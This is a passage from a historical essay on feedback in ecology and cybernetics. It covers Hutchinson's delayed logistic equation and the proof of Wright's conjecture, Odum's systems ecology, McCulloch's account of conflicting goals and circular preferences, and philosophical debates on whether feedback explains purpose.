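The calculation covered only small swings, so it left open whether a large disturbance could push a population into a lasting cycle even when rτ was below π/2. Mathematicians took more than sixty years to rule this out. Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025) recount in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* that the number theorist Edward Wright had reached an equivalent equation from a problem about prime numbers. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, had wanted to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, with an argument from probability.

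In 1955 Wright proved that every population governed by the equation settles at K if rτ is at most 3/2. He conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. He thought his methods would probably prove it up to about 1.567, but the work became so laborious that he didn't finish it. In 2014 Bánhelyi and three colleagues proved it up to 1.5706 with a calculation that took 78 days of processor time.

That left a gap of about 0.0002. Van den Berg and Jaquette closed it in *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) by studying the equation very near π/2, where the cycles first appear. They showed that the cycles exist only above π/2. Jones had proved in 1962 that at least one lasting cycle always exists above π/2, and Jaquette proved in 2019 that there is only one in which the population stays on each side of K for longer than the delay. *Stochastic Wright's Equation* (2026) treats a version with random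 disturbances.

### Does the equation describe animals?

Biologists have been less satisfied with the equation than mathematicians have. Baker and Röst (2019) report in *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* that the main objection is that the equation has no separate terms for births and deaths. Hutchinson's reasoning about eggs justifies a delay in births, but his equation delays the whole effect of crowding, so when the population shrinks, animals are dying because of past crowding.

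The best-known test of Hutchinson's equation used Australian sheep blowflies, which the entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept for nearly two years. Their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. Robert May fitted the equation to Nicholson's counts. In Hutchinson's equation, a 40-day cycle requires a delay of about 9 days, but Ruan gives the actual delay as about 15. In 1980 Gurney and colleagues wrote an equation with one term for new adults, which depends on how many flies were laying eggs a delay earlier, and another for present deaths. Their equation gave the right delay and also reproduced the two bursts of breeding that Nicholson had seen in each cycle. Hutchinson was right that delay could drive such cycles, but he put it in the wrong place in his equation.

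Lindström (2015), in *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation*, raised a more serious difficulty by combining nutrients and delayed populations, which Hutchinson had treated in separate halves of his paper. He modelled an organism living on a nutrient that flows in and out, as in a lake fed and drained by rivers. The organism takes time to turn food into new growth. However long this delay is, the population either dies out or settles at a steady level, without the lasting cycles of Hutchinson's equation. In Lindström's model a larger past population increases present growth, whereas in Hutchinson's equation it reduces it.

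Hutchinson ended the paper with a graph of scientific knowledge growing faster than exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but here each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the square of the amount and the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and the amount becomes infinite ten years from the start. Nothing can grow like this forever, and Hutchinson argued that a system that goes beyond its limits turns into something else.

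### Odum and systems ecology

The chemical half of the paper had the more direct influence on ecology, largely through Howard Thomas Odum, who became Hutchinson's graduate student in 1947. Hutchinson had him study the world's strontium. Odum found that the ratio of strontium to calcium in the oceans had not changed in 40 million years and took this as evidence that the strontium cycle balanced itself. But the ratio would also have stayed the same if rivers had kept delivering the two elements in the same proportions.

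In the 1950s Odum turned to studying the flow of energy at Silver Springs in Florida. He was continuing the work of Raymond Lindeman, whom Hutchinson had earlier supported and who had analysed how energy flows from plants to the animals that eat them and on to predators. Odum drew the flows as diagrams, then built matching electrical circuits, adjusting the resistors until the currents were proportional to the flows he had measured.

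The projects soon grew, and in 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission committed $360,000 to Odum's study of a Puerto Rican rain forest before and after three months of radiation. From the late 1960s, ecologists in the International Biological Program divided whole ecosystems into compartments, measured what each held and exchanged, and used the results to build computer models. *The History of the Ecosystem Concept* traces this style of modelling to Hutchinson, one of the first ecologists to treat parts of nature as "black boxes" with inputs and outputs.

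Taylor objected that systems ecologists often treated this bookkeeping as if it represented the relations that had produced the flows. An example shows why it doesn't. Suppose the algae in a lake hold 100 kg of phosphorus, and each day they take up 10 kg and lose 10 kg. Then suppose someone adds 20 kg to the algae's stock, and the daily uptake stays the same.

| How the daily loss depends on the stock | Loss on the next day | What happens to the stock |
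|---|---|---|
| It is always a tenth of the stock | 12 kg | Falls back towards 100 kg |
| It is always 10 kg | 10 kg | Stays at 120 kg |
| It shrinks as the stock grows | 8 kg | Keeps growing |

All three lakes had the same flow diagram before the addition, but only one corrects the disturbance, so the diagram alone doesn't show whether a lake will correct itself. This problem was hard to see in Odum's circuits because he used resistors. The current through a resistor rises in proportion to the voltage, so he had already assumed something like the self-correcting lake.

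Scientists can still use a budget to find gaps in their knowledge. From the late 1950s Charles David Keeling measured carbon dioxide in the air precisely, and comparing his measurements with government statistics on fuel use showed that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fuel was staying in the air. By the 1970s, calculations indicated that the ocean couldn't have taken up all the rest, so Keeling and others inferred that land plants were absorbing some of it. Field studies in the late 1990s showed that forests were indeed gaining mass.

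But Keeling could not use the budget to predict how much carbon plants would absorb in future. Extra carbon dioxide helps a plant only until it runs short of something else, and no one knew when that would happen. In 1973 he warned that how fast plant life would increase was practically unknown.

Researchers usually have to disturb a system to find out how it responds, as Odum did with his rain forest. In 1973 the ecologist David Schindler and his colleagues divided a lake in Ontario with a plastic curtain. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus to only one, and that half turned green with algae.

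## McCulloch on conflicting goals, computing nerves and society

In his closing paper, McCulloch took up the problem of conflicting goals. An animal can't eat and run away at the same time, so it has to choose, unlike a lake, which never has to choose between regulating its phosphorus and its oxygen.

McCulloch said the conference had asked what gives a machine a goal and what determines which goal it has. Like the other speakers, he answered the first question with activity in closed circuits. His answer to the second was that a goal is something the machine can compute from the differences it can detect. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees because it detects temperature, but it can't keep the room dry because it doesn't detect humidity. This answer limits the goals a machine can have but doesn't determine which of them it has, since someone still has to set the thermostat to 20.

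McCulloch named James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which he dated to 1784, as the first teleological machine, but there was one more than 150 years earlier. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 letter about a furnace, invented by Cornelis Drebbel, that kept its fire at any heat the user wanted.

McCulloch added a third kind of negative feedback loop, the appetitive, to homeostasis and servomechanisms. Its path runs partly through the outside world, as when a person watches their hand approach a cup. He admitted that the distinctions between the three were a bit arbitrary.

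### Conflicting goals

Two useful feedback loops can kill an animal if they act at the same time. McCulloch's example was swallowing and inhaling. He argued that the loops must be connected so that one inhibits the other, and that the same holds whenever an animal must choose between two goals. The losing need stays active and may return later at a bad moment. He regarded this as a disease of the interaction between loops, which can occur even when each loop works properly.

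Pike, the Columbia physiologist, rejected the example. He said that swallowing and breathing arise from different stimuli, so there is no need to assume that one inhibits the other, and he suspected that "inhibition" was just a name for a process no one understood. Later evidence favours McCulloch. Breathing stops for about a second during a swallow, even in people who can no longer choke on food because their windpipe has been surgically separated from the throat, so the pause seems to come from the nervous system.

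McCulloch then described experiments on rats deprived of both food and sex. At some degree of deprivation, half the rats choose food and half choose sex. If the two could be valued on a common scale, he reasoned, these rats should accept equal punishment to get either, but they accept far more for sex. When the experimenter starves the rats further, almost all choose food over sex, but they still choose sex over avoiding pain, and avoiding pain over food. McCulloch called this kind of circular preference a value anomaly, and concluded that "values are not magnitudes of any one kind".

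McCulloch gave no figures and no source for the story. When he retold it in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a 1952 lecture, the animals became "a hundred male rats", again without a source. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), he had said that experimenters in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had all found circular preferences, but he cited none of them. The one case he had seen himself came from his early work in aesthetics, where he asked people to compare three rectangles divided into 2, 3 and 5 equal parts.

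The best-known rat studies of the period could not have established the circle. Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931) reported experiments at Columbia University that measured a drive by how often a rat crossed an electrified grid in 20 minutes to reach food, water or a mate. The experimenters kept the rat's other drives as low as they could. Warden distrusted tests that offered a rat food and a mate together, because hunger and sexual deprivation affect each other. If McCulloch combined grid tests with choice tests, he was linking preferences from rats in different states.

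The circle might also belong to the group and to no single rat. Suppose three rats rank the goals as follows:

| Rat | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | Sex | Avoiding pain |
| 2 | Sex | Avoiding pain | Food |
| 3 | Avoiding pain | Food | Sex |

Each rat is consistent, but two out of three prefer food to sex, two prefer sex to avoiding pain, and two prefer avoiding pain to food. McCulloch described the same effect in an election among three candidates. However, consistent individuals can't produce majorities above two thirds in all three tests. If nine in ten rats had made the majority choice in each test, at least seven in ten would have had circular preferences themselves. McCulloch's "almost all" is therefore important, but he gave no numbers to support it.

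Even circular preferences in a single rat wouldn't rule out a common scale. Say food is worth 5 to a rat, sex 4, and avoiding a shock 3. The rat should cross the grid for either food or sex. But if the shock frightens it enough to lower the value of food to 2, it will cross for sex and not for food. The rat uses a single scale throughout, but the value of food has changed.

### Circular nets and the money pump

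McCulloch's argument is stronger as a claim about what a nervous system could do. In 1945 he showed that six nerve cells are enough for circular preferences. They form three loops, A, B and C, of which A inhibits B and B inhibits C. If A also inhibits C, the animal has a hierarchy with A at the top. If C inhibits A, it has what McCulloch called a heterarchy, with no highest good. (Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, points out that the dictionary meaning is rule by an alien.)

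McCulloch told the last Macy conference that such a net, if organised by chance, would have circular preferences half the time. The right figure is a quarter. Three pairwise preferences can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and only two of these are circular, one in each direction. He probably took the first two preferences as given, which leaves only the third to chance. His view is stronger for larger numbers of goals, though. The probability of a consistent ranking by chance falls to 12 per cent for five goals and to about one in ten million for ten, so luck would not plausibly explain an animal that ranks ten goals consistently.

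Natural selection might be the explanation, although McCulloch said in 1952 that there was no reason to expect a hierarchy to have greater survival value. In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an argument against circular preferences that philosophers now call the money pump. Suppose a man owns A, but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. He pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, so he ends up with A again, three pennies poorer.

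This argument is about what a sensible person should prefer, so it can't show that rats have no circular preferences. But it does suggest that such preferences have a drawback, and the circular net has a similar one when all three goals are available at once. Suppose loop A is active. It silences B, which frees C. C then silences A, which frees B, and B silences C, which frees A again. Control passes from A to C to B and back to A, in the same order as the man's trades, and the animal may keep turning from one goal to the next without achieving any. If the animal stayed with the food long enough, eating would end its hunger and break the cycle.

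Better evidence of circular preference came from people. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money. A student who always picks the partner who is better in two of the three respects will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Seventeen students (27 per cent) made circular choices, all in this direction. Coin tosses would produce circular choices about as often, but about half of them would run in the opposite direction.

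May's result supports McCulloch's advice to look for the mechanism behind a choice, since a simple rule for comparing unlike qualities produces the circle. The result doesn't show how common such circles are. When Michel Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined experiments on circular preference in 2011, they found that rankings that were consistent at any given moment but changed over time could account for nearly all the choices.

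### Computing with nerve cells

McCulloch's second question, about which goals a machine can have, led him to consider what nerve cells can compute. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) had treated a nerve cell as all-or-none, meaning that at any moment it either fires or doesn't. Its firing can therefore stand for a statement that is either true or false.

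Suppose cells A and B both connect to cell C. Four things can happen: A fires alone, B fires alone, both fire, or neither does. With no input, C can't fire. In each of the other three cases the wiring may make C fire or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. C might fire only when both do, for example, or only when A fires without B.

If something else, such as a reverberating circuit, keeps exciting C, C can also fire when A and B are both silent. This doubles the number of functions to 16, which are all the ways the truth of one statement can depend on the truth of two others. An animal needs the extra eight to respond to an absence, such as no light in either eye. McCulloch wrote that with memory and enough cells, such a net could compute any computable number. A brain has a limited number of cells, but a person can extend its memory by making marks and reading them later.

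The number of cells in a brain limits how it can represent what the eye sees. McCulloch put that number at about 10 billion, or roughly 2 to the power 33. (Modern counts are nearer 86 billion.) One eye has over 100 million light receptors, each either signalling or silent, so the eye can be in more than 2 to the power of 100 million states. No brain could give each state its own cell. Instead, the retina picks out coincidences and abrupt changes and sends this summary to the brain along about a million fibres, so an animal can pursue only what it can work out from the summary.

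McCulloch thought that much of the detailed wiring must come from learning, because genes couldn't specify every connection. He imagined one cell that can make a second fire, and a third that can't quite do so. If the third is active while the first is firing the second, its connection to the second grows until it can fire that cell alone. A dog could learn this way to salivate at a bell that rings when food arrives. The psychologist Donald Hebb is famous for a very similar rule in *The Organization of Behavior*, published a year after McCulloch's paper (Young and Brown's *Drives* gives the date as 1949). McCulloch credited the idea that nerve cells grow with use to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal.

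McCulloch added a second hypothesis to explain why animals repeat what succeeds. He suggested that because success ends the activity that led to it, the cells keep the last pattern of firing, much as iron keeps the magnetism of the last strong field applied to it. No separate part of the brain would have to signal satisfaction. He saw no way to prove this, and at the last Macy conference he said there was no evidence that growth with use persisted anywhere in the central nervous system.

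The later research on pain contradicted him on that point. Physiologists have also found cells deep in the brain that release dopamine in response to unexpected rewards, and the dopamine affects how connections elsewhere change. This is much like the remote signal of satisfaction that McCulloch hoped to do without.

### Prediction, war and society

Wiener's wartime mathematics of prediction had gone into what McCulloch called "engines of death and destruction". McCulloch retold a story in which Leonardo da Vinci killed his mechanic to keep the submarine secret from a conqueror, and he doubted that Wiener was any happier about how people were using his theory.

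McCulloch hoped to use the same mathematics to prevent wars. He dreamed of a world society "with sufficient inverse feedback to prevent another and perhaps last holocaust". In the meantime, people might learn to recognise the circuits that build up to open aggression and reduce their gain. The Macy group discussed arms races as an example. If one country adds $1.50 to its military budget for every dollar its rival adds, and the rival adds 80 cents for every dollar in return, the gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. An increase of $100 million then comes back as $120 million, then $144 million. If the first country cuts its response to $1.20, the gain falls to 0.96 and the race slowly dies away, even though the rival still adds 80 cents for every dollar.

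Wiener proposed finding such circuits by comparing records over time. If rises in one country's spending tend to come a year before rises in another's, the first may be causing the second. If the second country's rises also tend to come before the first's, there may be feedback. The method fails when two records match perfectly, because each then predicts the other equally well.

The method also needs a lot of data. McCulloch wrote that collecting "long-time runs of data" would take years, and that until then no one could say whether negative feedback keeps human groups stable. According to his later summary, Wiener was less hopeful and doubted that the method would work on social problems at all, because the records of human behaviour were too short. Short records make chance correlations more likely. With 50 yearly figures, two unrelated series will show a correlation stronger than 0.2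 about one time in six, even if each year is independent of the last. With 5,000 readings, which a physiologist can take from a nerve in minutes, chance would hardly ever produce a correlation of 0.05. Collecting data for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because a society changes in the meantime.

The historian Peter Taylor reads McCulloch's hopes as an example of post-war "technocratic optimism", the belief that experts could manage society from data without taking sides. McCulloch did say that trying to better the world was a job for arts like medicine and engineering, and that he didn't want to infect sociology with it. But a regulating loop needs a target that someone has to choose. If values have no common measure, as McCulloch had just argued, people can't choose a society's target from data alone.

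McCulloch feared what people would do with weapons, and his paper contains no warning about machines that escape human control. Wiener publicly refused to help a missile maker in January 1947, and he later recalled warning of the social dangers of the new machines in *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In 1960 he warned in the journal *Science* that machines might act too fast for people to stop them, so their purposes had better be the ones people really want.

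### Does feedback capture purpose?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the 1943 paper that McCulloch was building on. He noted that its definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it, and that it never defines the "correlation" a purposeful object is supposed to reach. If any relation counts, a stone rolling downhill reaches a correlation with the valley floor. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without bringing in human purposes. A torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship's engines, and nothing in its movements shows whether its goal is the sound, the ship or the explosion.

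Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They imagined a car chasing a man down a road to run him over, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if automatic controls replaced the driver. If the car swerves whenever the man dodges, an observer has the same evidence of purpose with or without a driver. They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself.

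Taylor then supplied one, in which a purposeful act comes from a desire for some result and a belief that the act will bring it about. The driver of the car has this desire and belief, but the automatic controls don't. He added that in 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had put forward virtually the same theory as Rosenblueth and Wiener, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as his examples.

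Beliefs can explain why people search for things that don't exist, which the 1943 theory can't do. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had required some signal from the goal to direct the act. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, with no mouse there to send it signals.

A defender of feedback can answer by placing the goal inside the animal. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive. On this view, the cat compares what it sees with the sight of a mouse, which its brain can store even when the hole is empty. This solves the problem of the empty mousehole but raises McCulloch's second question again, because we still have to explain why the cat has that target and not another.

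Many biologists and philosophers have looked for the answer in evolution. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, argued that goal-directed behaviour depends on a program, which is coded information shaped by natural selection that exists before the behaviour starts. Negative feedback often makes such behaviour more precise, but in his view its defining feature is a mechanism that starts it. This fits the snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim, a case the feedback theory had trouble explaining. But Mayr defined a program as information that leads a process towards a goal, so his definition relies on the idea it is meant to explain.

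In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk answered Richard Taylor by arguing that negative feedback does explain purposiveness, and that evolution explains how living things came to have feedback systems. He added that evolution itself has no purpose and is not a negative feedback system.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, a test that applies to both organisms and machines. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. A torpedo has a steering loop because engineers wanted it to reach ships, and a cat has hunting loops because they helped its ancestors catch food. The negative feedback in Hutchinson's lake keeps the phosphorus steady, but that isn't why the feedback is there, so by Wright's test it isn't the feedback's function.
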